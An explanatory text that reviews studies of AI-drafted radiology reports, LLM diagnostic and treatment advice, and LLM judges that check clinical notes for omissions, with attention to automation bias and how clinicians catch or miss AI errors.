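Researchers often score a generated report by counting the words it shares with the radiologist's report. Suppose the radiologist wrote "There is no pleural effusion" and the draft has "There is pleural effusion". The draft uses four of the radiologist's five words and adds none, so the false sentence scores 0.89 with the formula used earlier for message drafts, 2PR / (P + R). "Pleural spaces are clear" means the same as the radiologist's sentence but shares only one word with it, so it scores 0.22.

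ReXVal, a dataset that Feiyang Yu and colleagues published in 2023, contains radiologists' error counts instead. As *RadRef* (2026) describes it, six radiologists compared four candidate reports with the original report for each of 50 chest X-ray studies. They counted clinically significant and insignificant errors separately, in six categories. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) lists the categories, and the invented draft has an error in five of them:

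- a false finding (the edema)
- an omitted finding (the nodule)
- a wrong location (the effusion)
- a wrong severity (the heart)
- a comparison that the reference report does not contain (the "previous X-ray")
- an omitted change since an earlier image, which is impossible here because the patient has no earlier image.

The omitted nodule is clinically significant because it could be an early cancer. The false edema could lead a doctor to prescribe more diuretics, so most radiologists would probably call it significant too. They might disagree about the effusion, since reporting it on the wrong side matters a great deal if someone plans to drain it but hardly at all otherwise. ReXVal would do little to settle that disagreement because, as *ReEvalMed* (2025) points out, the dataset contains the radiologists' error counts but not their reasons for considering an error significant.

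The counts also depend on report length. *RaTEScore* (2024) notes that reports of fewer than ten words commonly have no errors in ReXVal, while those of more than 25 words average over three. A ranking by total errors could therefore favor a system that writes very little. ReXVal also doesn't show how often report generators make errors. According to *RadRef*, the candidate reports in ReXVal are real reports on other patients, chosen because automatic metrics rated them as similar to the original.

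Other researchers have built automatic metrics that account for significance. One, *FineRadScore* (2024), generates line-by-line corrections to a draft and rates the severity of each error on a five-level scale: no error, not actionable, actionable but not urgent, urgent, and emergent. The missed nodule would probably be actionable but not urgent, and a missed large pneumothorax would be emergent, whereas ReXVal would count both simply as significant.

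People who design such tests don't always agree with radiologists about significance. *RadMatch* (2026) describes a newer metric that compares reports finding by finding. For its benchmark, the researchers planted errors that they intended to be clinically significant. Four radiologists examined the reports without knowing where the errors were, and they graded 71% of the hallucinations as insignificant, because an added finding is often benign. A radiologist with little time may therefore do better to search the image for a missing finding than to remove every harmless addition.

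Scoring a draft against a radiologist's report also assumes that the radiologist was right. If she overlooked the nodule and the model found it, the model's correct finding would count as false. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), radiologists who rated both kinds of report found errors that required changing a sentence in 11.0% of the radiologist-written reports and 12.3% of the generated ones.

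### What 101 studies measured

*Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (Huang, Zhu and Ni, 2026) reviewed 101 peer-reviewed studies from radiology and related fields and judged none to be at low risk of bias. The reviewers could not combine any of the main results because the studies' tasks and definitions differed too much. They rated the certainty of the evidence as very low for expert acceptance, expert preference, safety and workflow burden.

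In one large comparison of chest X-ray reports, readers rated unreviewed generated reports almost as highly as radiologists' reports. They accepted the generated reports in 70.5% of ratings and the radiologists' reports in 73.3%. They noted missed findings in 18.5% of ratings for generated reports and 17.8% for radiologists' reports, and false findings in 11.3% and 9.7%, respectively. Each type of report received 8,580 ratings, but readers rated the same reports repeatedly, so the comparison is less precise than it would be with that many independent ratings.

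The effect on workload depended on the task. In a study of brain MRI scans, AI assistance shortened the reading time from 61 to 53 seconds. In another study, radiologists edited drafts of the "impression", the short conclusion at the end of a report. They spent 18 seconds on a model's draft and 12 on a radiologist's, and changed about twice as many words in the model's.

Few of the 101 studies provide much evidence about human review. A system generated the report on its own in 66 of them, and clinicians worked with drafts under supervision in only 15. The reviewers identified six studies with interpretable safety results, and only two of those involved supervised drafting. The outcomes they chose did not include the share of draft errors that clinicians fail to correct.

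### Drafted reports in live use

*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger test of supervised drafting at Northwestern Medicine, a system of 12 hospitals in the Chicago area. The study compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported using drafts to the same number they had reported before adopting the tool. The average time fell by 15.5%, from 189 to 160 seconds. At that rate, work that had required about 79 shifts would take 67. A control group of radiologists without drafts did not become faster.

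Other radiologists rated the accuracy of 800 signed reports without knowing which half had started as drafts. The rating depended mainly on critical findings, meaning those where an error would change the patient's immediate care. The two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or in how often they contained omissions or extraneous content. Radiologists later issued corrections to 17 of the 11,980 reports that had started as drafts and to 16 of the earlier ones.

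These results are more useful to a hospital than the simulation with draft replies to patients, because the team compared signed reports with and without AI. The radiologists also edited heavily, with changes amounting to a median of 31% of the draft's words for chest X-rays and 63% for other X-rays, compared with 9% for the scribe notes at the University of California, Davis.

But the study was not randomized. Radiologists had to select the template that contained the draft, so they may have avoided it for difficult images. The raters were unanimous on only 61% of the reports, and with such imprecise ratings a small loss of accuracy could go unnoticed. The published results also don't give the number of errors in the drafts, so readers can't tell how many the radiologists caught.

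The Northwestern team also used the report generator as a detector. A program searched each new draft for an unexpected pneumothorax that needed urgent attention. It ran on 97,651 X-rays without showing its results to clinicians and flagged 78 of them, 56 correctly. The radiologists' final reports contained 33 such urgent cases, and the program had flagged 24 of them (73%). Commercial detectors that work directly on the image find between 63% and 90% of pneumothoraxes, though those figures include ones the care team already knows about. Because the program answered a single yes-or-no question, the team could count hits and misses, as researchers had done for the sepsis alert. To evaluate the rest of the report, the team had to rely on the opinions of radiologists who often disagreed.

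The flags were ready a median of 24 seconds after the X-ray, while radiologists notified the care team after a median of 24.5 minutes. In one case, a preliminary reading missed a large pneumothorax, and the emergency department discharged the patient, then had to call them back six hours later. An early warning might have prevented this, even if the radiologist had never used the draft.

*A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller live study in three Chinese hospitals. Two groups of junior radiologists reported on the same 296 patients, one group with drafts and the other without. Drafts reduced the average time from 148 to 121 seconds and raised the average quality score from 4.12 to 4.36. A senior radiologist then revised and finalized the reports, but many hospitals don't have the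 staff for this second check.

A hospital in Singapore combined a detector with a drafted report. The detector looked for ten findings and showed each suspected one with a probability and a heat map on the image. The radiologist accepted or rejected them one by one, and the software put the accepted findings into an editable report. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026) found that the median reporting time for 1,054 chest X-rays fell from two minutes to 32 seconds. For X-rays that the system classified as normal, it fell to 12 seconds.

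The radiologists rejected at least one suggested finding in 46.7% of cases but added a finding in only 3.1%. Either the detector missed very little, or the radiologists no longer searched as carefully for what it had missed. The study did not assess accuracy, so it can't show which explanation is correct.

Twelve seconds is not necessarily too short. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes a study of 18,680 chest X-rays in which radiologists spent 13.1 seconds on normal X-rays without AI and 10.8 seconds with it. On X-rays with findings, AI saved no time. In both studies, AI saved the most time on images where it had found nothing. Omissions are also easiest to overlook on these images, because the radiologist has no finding to check and little reason to keep looking.

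### Does having the image prevent automation bias?

There are good reasons to expect review to work better for an X-ray report than for a discharge summary. The radiologist has the image on her screen and can compare most sentences with it in seconds. She can also spot omissions, because a nodule is visible whether or not the draft mentions it. And radiologists who supervise trainees are already used to correcting other people's drafts.

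In experiments, however, radiologists have followed wrong AI results even with the image in front of them. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart. Each time, they decided whether the patient needed a CT scan for a possible tumor. They had no AI in the first session. In the other three, they saw a made-up result for each image, "normal" or "abnormal", which they believed came from a real AI program. The result was wrong for 12 of the 90 images.

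Four of the 12 images showed a lung cancer that the supposed program had labeled normal. Without AI, the radiologists failed to follow up 2.7% of these cancers. With the wrong result, they failed to follow up between 21% and 33%, depending on how the researchers presented it. On the eight images without cancer that the program had labeled abnormal, the share of unnecessary CT recommendations rose from 51% to between 80% and 86%. The analysis excluded one radiologist who had guessed the purpose of the study. The figures for missed cancers therefore come from only five people and four images, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

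The radiologists missed the fewest cancers, 21%, in the session in which the program drew a box around suspicious areas on the images it called abnormal. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes left them more attention for the other images. But this session always came last, after the radiologists had already seen every image three times. The radiologists also recommended more unnecessary scans when they believed the AI result would stay in the patient's file, possibly because they did not want a record of disagreeing with it. A hospital that stores every draft next to the signed report could create the same pressure to agree.

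Experience offers some protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the mammogram experiment mentioned earlier, such suggestions lowered inexperienced readers' accuracy from 80% to 20%, a much larger drop than among very experienced readers. This is a reason for caution about giving drafts to junior radiologists, although the Chinese study suggests that good drafts could also help them a lot.

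A doctor can read the image correctly and still follow wrong advice about what to do next. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents classified breast images and chose how to manage each patient after seeing a risk estimate that was sometimes wrong. When the estimate was wrong but they classified the image correctly, they still changed the management to match the estimate in 19.4% of cases. Looking at the image is a good way to check whether a draft is right about a nodule, but it is less helpful for checking whether the patient needs a biopsy.

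All of this is consistent with the Northwestern results. The experiments measured what radiologists do when AI is wrong, whereas the Northwestern team averaged over all drafts, most of which may have been right about the important findings. Correct AI results made the radiologists in Bernstein's experiment more accurate, so the benefit of good drafts could hide the harm from bad ones in the average. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers for 1,000 X-rays that each contain one important finding.

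| | X-rays | Missed without drafts | Missed with drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft includes the finding | 900 | 45 (5%) | 18 (2%) |
| Draft omits the finding | 100 | 5 (5%) | 30 (30%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 48 |

When the draft omitted a finding, the radiologists missed six times as many findings as they would have without a draft. Comparing only the totals would hide this increase and suggest that drafts had made no difference. The hospital might still accept this trade-off, but it should do so knowingly, especially if a software update could increase the number of omissions.

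Researchers can separate the two effects only if they know which drafts are wrong. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) planted one to three errors in half of the drafts for 20 chest CT scans. Three readers, two of them residents, produced reports by editing either a draft or a standard template for a normal scan. Drafts cut the median reporting time from 573 to 435 seconds. An independent radiologist found about 8 clinically significant errors in the 30 reports edited from drafts and 11 in the 29 edited from templates.

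This is encouraging, and the drafts with planted errors did not lead to significantly worse reports either. But the study was far too small to rule out a substantial effect, and four of its seven authors worked part-time for a radiology AI company. GPT-4 wrote the drafts from the original radiologists' findings, so apart from the planted errors they were probably more accurate than a real generator's. The software highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, whether true or false. Like the links in a record summary, this highlighting does not help readers notice what the draft omits.

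## Diagnostic and treatment advice: checking an answer that has no single source

A radiologist can check a drafted report against the X-ray, but a doctor who asks an LLM for a diagnosis or treatment advice has no single source to check the answer against. Good advice has to agree with both the medical evidence and the patient's record, and no document combines the two. The doctor has to combine them herself, which takes the same knowledge she hoped to get from the LLM.

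Suppose a clinician asks how to treat a 74-year-old woman's third bladder infection since spring. The patient's kidneys work at about a quarter of normal capacity. The AI's answer recommends a single 100 mg dose of nitrofurantoin, a first-choice antibiotic for bladder infections.

The single dose is a factual error. Patients usually take nitrofurantoin for about five days, and the model may have confused it with fosfomycin, which doctors give as one dose. A doctor who checks any drug reference will find the mistake.

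Nitrofurantoin is a first-choice antibiotic, as the doctor can confirm in the same reference. But it is unsuitable for this patient, because weak kidneys pass too little of the drug into the urine and leave more of it in the blood, where it can do damage. To notice the problem, the doctor has to connect the recommendation with a blood test that the answer doesn't mention.

The answer also omits a urine culture, which a patient with repeated infections needs to show which antibiotics still work against her bacteria. The doctor could confirm every statement in the answer and still not order the culture, unless she already knew that it belonged in the plan.

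### Trained physicians and planted errors

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested whether physicians who have studied the weaknesses of LLMs can resist wrong advice. Their trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2026. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output.

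Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, use conventional resources or do both. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones trained doctors should be able to identify.

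For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each. They then chose the most likely diagnosis and up to three next steps. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing who had received the flawed advice. The best final diagnosis earned 18 points, a reasonable alternative 9, and a correct next step 1.

| Average score | Unchanged advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
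|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Most likely diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the whole loss came from the other three, the physicians lost about 28 points on each. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the wrong advice may have been larger.

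The trial had no group working without AI, so the 14-point difference combines the harm from wrong advice with the help that the other group got from right advice. The trial also can't show whether the training helped, because every physician had it, but 20 hours were clearly not enough. The scores mainly measured diagnosis. A physician who forgot a necessary test lost only about a point, so the results show little about how well physicians notice missing steps.

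In 2026 the same group reported a way to reduce the problem. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 trained physicians saw recommendations from the newer ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six cases. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light that the researchers had derived from the ratings of three other LLMs. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others, although the true gain could plausibly be between 1 and 14 points.

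The traffic light gave physicians a reason to examine some answers more closely than others, which fluent text does not. But the trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. People had also inserted the errors into otherwise sound recommendations, and other models may find such errors more easily than mistakes they would make themselves.

### Trials that found a benefit

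As with drafted imaging reports, advice that is mostly right can improve physicians' decisions on average even though wrong advice misleads them. The trials' results differ on how often it does.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some physicians access to GPT-4 and others only conventional resources. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians could have gained much more from it than they did.

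A later trial of decisions about patient care had a better result. *Better Together* (Mitchell, 2025), written for the Boston hospital where some of the researchers work, reports that physicians with a chatbot made safer decisions than colleagues without one and spent more time on each case. The extra time may explain part of the benefit, since a physician who thinks longer about a case may improve her plan regardless of what the chatbot contributes.

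The order of work might also matter, because a physician who forms her own opinion first can compare the model's answer with it. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested both orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. According to the summary of that trial in *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026), physicians did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, but physicians working with the AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

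Bokov and colleagues also describe two meta-analyses from 2026, in which clinicians with an LLM did better on average than clinicians without one on several measures of diagnosis. The size of the benefit varied with the model, the study design and the type of case. Many of the pooled studies had a substantial risk of bias, and studies that found no benefit may have gone unpublished, so the true average benefit is probably smaller than the published one.

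Most of this evidence comes from written cases, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out. In a written case, someone has already selected the relevant facts, so the kidney test would be in the text for both the model and the physician to see. In a busy clinic, the doctor might forget to include it in her question, and the model would then give advice that is wrong for her patient, even though it fits the facts she entered.

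Physicians also reject good advice. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians trusted a reasoning model without outside tools in 67 cases where it was wrong and distrusted it in 37 where it was right. They made significantly fewer of these misjudgments with a model that used tools and showed its steps. A hospital that responded to the Qazi trial by telling its physicians to be more suspicious might therefore prevent some misplaced trust but also lead them to reject more correct advice.

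### Rating the harm of 4,249 possible actions

To judge how much harm advice could do, someone has to decide what a doctor should have done in each case and how serious it would be to do otherwise. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built on such decisions. Its current version includes model tests from April to June 2026.

The cases come from Stanford, where primary care physicians had sent written questions to specialists. The team chose ten cases from each of ten specialties and altered details so that nobody could recognize the patients. Eight LLMs then proposed appropriate and inappropriate actions for each case, such as ordering a test, prescribing a drug or arranging follow-up. After the team merged duplicates, 4,249 actions remained.

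Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each option independently on a scale from 1 to 9:

- A rating of 7 or more means that the doctor should take the action, so a plan without it contains an omission.
- A rating of 3 or less means that she should not, so a plan that recommends it contains an error of commission.
- Ratings from 4 to 6 mean that the benefit is uncertain.

The raters also graded the harm from each error as mild, moderate or severe. An error counted as severe only if all three agreed; otherwise it dropped to the next grade down. On the options they considered clearly appropriate or inappropriate, the three ratings lay within two points of each other 95.5% of the time. That is far better agreement than clinicians reached on errors in visit notes, perhaps because the raters judged one named action for one patient and did not have to search a text for errors.

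Wu and colleagues tested 45 LLMs, concentrating on 20 recent ones, and four clinical tools that search medical articles and guidelines before answering (retrieval-augmented generation). The LLMs included models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, open-weight models, and medical models such as Google's MedGemma. An LLM judge compared each plan with the ratings.

A physician who followed the advice exactly would have risked severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The four clinical tools had the lowest rates. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than following any of the systems. That comparison is fair when the patient would wait months for a specialist, but less so when the doctor could phone one.

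Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. A physician who read every plan and struck out every dangerous recommendation would have removed fewer than one in five of those errors. *IatroBench* (2026), a separate test of six models, shows the same pattern. On its harm scale, omissions averaged between 0.79 and 2.28 points, while harmful recommendations averaged no more than 0.61. A version of Claude Opus did the scoring, and Claude Opus was also one of the six models, so the ranking of models is less reliable than the overall pattern.

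The share of omissions depends partly on the review standard, as it did for visit notes. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their judge was very strict and often counted an action as missing when the plan only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counseling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. Requiring all three raters to agree reduced the number of severe errors. These two choices affect the totals in opposite directions, so the rates are more useful for comparing systems than for predicting how many patients would be harmed.

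The team also wrote ten variants of each case, adding or changing details that specialists agreed should not change the advice. Every model did worse on the variants.

In the same project, 101 American generalist physicians each wrote management plans for six cases. They had conventional resources for two cases, GPT-5.4 for two and any tool they liked for the other two. Their plans were better when they had access to AI, but still scored lower than those of leading models alone. The physicians who used GPT-5.4 averaged fewer than two rounds of messages with it and left many of its appropriate recommendations out of their plans.

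If the physicians had added everything GPT-5.4 recommended to what they wrote themselves, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' plans or the model's. The physicians added useful actions that the model had missed, but they also discarded some of its useful recommendations. On this test, selecting from the model's advice therefore produced lower scores than accepting all of it would have. The raters considered only medical harm and ignored cost, which favors long plans, and the cases were mostly puzzling outpatient problems with low urgency. Even so, the result casts some doubt on the idea that physicians make advice safer by filtering it.

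### Warnings about the clinician's own plan

A clinic can also reverse the arrangement, so that the clinician decides and the model looks for errors in her decision. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has done this with a program called AI Consult. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year of supervised practice, see most of its patients. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the program works.

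The clinician documents the visit as usual. Whenever she moves on from an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the program sends what she has written so far to GPT-4o, which returns a color, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concerns. Yellow appears as a bell that she can open or ignore. Red opens a window that she has to acknowledge before continuing, but she can keep her decision.

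In early tests, the model reviewed the plan only when the patient was about to leave for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was uncomfortable retracting it. Penda moved the check earlier and cut the average response time to under three seconds.

The team randomly gave half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to AI Consult and compared 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. AI Consult ran silently for the other clinicians, so the team knew which warnings they would have received. Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had access to it. Clinicians with access made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

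Korom and colleagues also report that the program would prevent one diagnostic error in about every 18 visits and one treatment error in about every 14. Together with the percentages, these figures imply that roughly 35% of visits without AI Consult had a diagnostic error and 55% had a treatment error. With the program, the shares would be about 29% and 48%, a worthwhile reduction that still leaves most of the errors.

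During the first month, clinicians who saw red warnings left nearly as many problems uncorrected as those who never saw them. Penda then coached its staff, appointed enthusiastic colleagues as advisers and told clinicians how they compared with one another. The share of red warnings left uncorrected fell substantially. The share of visits that triggered a red warning also fell, from 45% to 35%, which suggests that clinicians were learning to avoid the errors.

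OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis. The raters also judged only what the clinicians had written. If a warning led a clinician to record a symptom she had already asked about, the record improved without any change in the patient's care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group did not feel better, a difference that could be due to chance.

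*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomized trial that looked at patients' outcomes directly. The trial followed patients of 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics for 14 days. Experts judged that treatment had failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians used AI Consult and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

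After the team adjusted for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the result was compatible with odds from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raters again preferred the records from the AI group, which were more likely to contain an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. Most patients in primary care recover within two weeks even after a mediocre decision, so a trial of this size could easily miss a small benefit. Agweyu and colleagues also caution that the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

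An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings from the trial and considered 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged their response justified in only 284 cases. Clinicians had rejected all the advice in at most 232 of the other 716 cases, so in at least 484 they had followed some or all of it. Since nearly all the advice was sound, many of them had probably acted on one part of a warning and neglected another.

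This arrangement leaves the human much less to check. If the doctor treating the bladder infection had prescribed nitrofurantoin herself, a warning about the patient's kidneys would give her one claim to check, and she would know which test result to look up. A warning about the missing urine culture would be just as easy to check, although she might never have noticed the omission if a model had written the plan. She has also examined the patient and formed a view before the model produces anything, so its answer can't shape her first impression. When the model is wrong, she can keep her own plan, whereas a physician who rejects a complete plan from an LLM has to start again.

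The clinician still has to find the errors that the model overlooks. Penda added the green mark because clinicians were waiting to see whether a warning would appear, but a tired clinician could easily read it as approval. Like the silent sepsis alarm, a green mark shows only that the software found no problem.

Like the sepsis score, the warnings have a threshold, but Penda sets it through the model's written instructions and examples. When the model gave too many red warnings about incomplete patient histories, the team rewrote these to make it more lenient. To learn the effect of new wording, Penda has to run the model again and have clinicians judge the new warnings, rather than recount stored scores.

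### What a citation can confirm

Some tools, including OpenEvidence, which many American clinicians use, try to supply the missing source by citing medical literature in their answers. Wu and colleagues cite an industry estimate that more than 100 million Americans received care in 2025 from a physician who had used this kind of clinical AI tool. The clinical tools in their benchmark had the fewest severe errors, but the team did not evaluate the citations, so the result doesn't show whether the references supported the advice or helped anyone check it.

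A citation is most useful for catching false facts. If the answer about nitrofurantoin linked to a treatment guideline, the doctor could open it and see that the course lasts five days. But a reference alone proves very little. Heydari and Alavi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, warn that LLMs can produce citations with convincing details for articles that don't exist, or cite real articles that are irrelevant. A working link shows that the article exists, but the doctor has to read the passage to know whether it is relevant.

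References may also make wrong advice more persuasive, because a physician who sees four of them under an answer may feel that someone has already checked it. Nobody in these trials tested this directly, but Bokov and colleagues describe related experiments with explanations. In one, LLM-written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although the explanations contained a fair number of errors. In another, biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and showing them a visual explanation did not remove the effect.

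Like links from a summary to the record, citations can support what an answer says without showing what it leaves out. A citation may lead to the page that recommends nitrofurantoin but not to the one that warns against it in patients with weak kidneys, and the urine culture missing from the plan has no citation. The doctor would do better to open the guideline's section on repeated infections and compare all its steps with the plan, with the patient's latest blood tests at hand. That takes several minutes, and she has to know that three infections since spring count as repeated infections.

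## Using a second model to check the first

Clinicians rarely have time to compare a whole note, summary or answer with its source. An LLM judge can check every note against the full transcript, and fatigue and time pressure don't affect it. But to help before sign-off, it has to find errors in a single draft without raising so many false alarms that clinicians ignore its warnings. Ideally, it would find the errors that clinicians are most likely to miss.

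*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tests this on 500 pairs of notes. It comes from the same team as the census of three AI scribes. The team sells evaluation software and recommends a method of its own design, but it has released the pairs, the prompts and nearly all of the judgements.

### Building notes with one known error

The team needed notes in which it knew exactly what was missing. It could not simply treat clinicians' notes as correct. When it compared 98 of them from two public collections with their transcripts, every one had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. The team therefore built its own pairs:

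1. A model listed the facts in a transcript without access to any note. Other models checked the list for unsupported or trivial facts, and the team discarded lists that still had serious problems after one revision.
2. The team used the list to correct the clinician's note. The corrected note became the clean half of the pair.
3. The team made a copy of the clean note with a single error. In 298 copies it removed a fact, and in 202 it added or altered something.
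4. For the removals, a panel of models from different companies checked that the fact was gone and that the note still read naturally.

Removing a fact completely was difficult because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place in a note. A symptom, for example, might appear in the history and again in the reasoning behind the diagnosis. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, only 71 passed the check. The benchmark therefore also includes pairs in which a fragment of the fact, or a full second mention, remains elsewhere in the note.

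A judge scores the two notes in a pair separately. Paired discrimination is the share of pairs in which the flawed note gets the lower score, plus half the share of pairs that tie. A perfect judge would reach 1, and a coin flip 0.5. One judge gave the note with the omission the lower score in 43% of pairs and tied the two notes in 41%, so its paired discrimination was 0.43 + 0.41/2, or about 0.63.

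### Why judges overlook what is missing

That was the best omission result among eight versions of a judge, all based on the same GPT model. The versions differed in whether the prompt covered only unsupported content or also missing content, whether the output was a yes/no answer or a score out of ten, and whether the software ran the prompt once or eight times. They reached 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

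Even these figures overstate how well the judges would do in a hospital, which has no clean copy to compare a draft with. On single notes, none of the eight versions could tell notes with omissions from complete ones without too many false alarms. The two that flagged the most omissions caught 40% and 42% of the affected notes, but they also flagged 32% of the complete ones. A Gemini model showed the same gap between added and missing content. However, one version of that judge caught about 20% of notes with omissions while wrongly flagging less than 4% of complete ones, so the choice of model makes some difference.

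The team's explanation is that an omission leaves no text to inspect. If a note contains a wrong dose, the judge can compare that phrase with the transcript. If the note leaves out an allergy, a judge asked "is anything missing?" has no indication of where to look. The paper cites AbsenceBench, an earlier study outside medicine, which traces the problem to LLMs' attention mechanism. This mechanism relates pieces of text to one another, and a gap gives it no text to relate. When the AbsenceBench researchers put markers where they had deleted something, the models found many more of the deletions. Marking the gaps in a clinical note would require already knowing what is missing.

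If the explanation is right, asking the same question more forcefully should do little, while giving the judge specific facts to look for should help. The team tried new wordings, repeated votes and software that rewrites prompts. All of these changed how often the judge raised a flag, but none made the flags accurate enough to use.

### Turning missing facts into a checklist

What did help was to replace the open question with many small ones. Suppose a patient tells her doctor that she is allergic to clindamycin, an antibiotic, and the draft note leaves this out. The team's pipeline works as follows:

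1. A model reads only the transcript and lists the clinically important facts. There are about 39 per note, and the allergy is one of them.
2. A second pass removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the others by importance. It grades the allergy as critical.
3. For each fact, the judge answers whether the note contains it fully, partly or not at all. A further pass checks the facts that seem to be absent.
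4. If any critical fact is absent, the software flags the note and names the fact.

Listing the facts and answering separately for each one both improve scores on omissions. On a held-out set of 151 pairs, an ordinary judge scored 0.57, rising to 0.63 with the list of facts in its prompt. A simpler pipeline that answered separately for each fact on a similar list scored 0.79. Giving the ordinary judge more computing time to reason, without a list, raised its score to 0.67, so more computation helps but does not replace checking each fact on a list.

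The final rule also affects how many notes with omissions the software catches. With the same number of false alarms, the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% of the held-out notes with an omission, while a threshold on the share of facts each note contains caught 7.6%. One missing fact among 38 barely changes that share, which averaged 95.3% in clean notes and 92.9% in notes with an omission.

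A cheaper method uses a single prompt that tells the model to list the facts, check them and give the note a score. The software flags any note that scores below 10 out of 10 in at least two of three runs. On the larger evaluation set of 293 omissions and 112 clean notes, the two methods compare as follows:

| | Fact-by-fact pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
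| Notes with a critical omission flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Complete notes wrongly flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Reported cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the clinician gets | The missing fact and its importance | A score below 10 |

Both methods missed most omissions when the note still mentioned the removed fact elsewhere. Of these 57 notes, the pipeline flagged none and the single prompt flagged four. Such omissions may do less harm, since a careful reader can still find the fact. But the remaining mention is usually under a different heading, so a doctor who looks for an examination finding in the examination section will not see it there.

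The pipeline is also bad at detecting additions, with a paired discrimination of 0.66, because an invented symptom doesn't remove any fact from the checklist. The single prompt scored 0.98 on additions and alterations. A hospital using the pipeline would need a second judge for invented content.

### What 1,000 notes would look like

The percentages are easier to judge as numbers of notes. Suppose a hospital runs each method on 1,000 notes, 100 of which contain an omission. This 10% rate is hypothetical, and the true rate depends heavily on the review standard.

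| Per 1,000 notes | Fact-by-fact pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Flags raised | 49 | 93 |
| Omissions found | 25 | 37 |
| False alarms | 24 | 56 |
| Omissions left | 75 | 63 |

About half of the pipeline's flags would be correct, compared with 40% of the single prompt's. Both rates are much higher than the original sepsis alarm's, which was roughly one in eight. The pipeline's flags would also be quick to check, because the clinician only has to see whether the note records the clindamycin allergy, whereas with a score of 9 out of 10 she has to go back through the whole visit.

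The unflagged notes are more worrying. The pipeline would leave 951 notes unflagged, and 75 of them (8%) would still contain an omission. With the single prompt, the share would be 7%. Since 10% of all notes had an omission, a clinician would learn very little from the absence of a flag.

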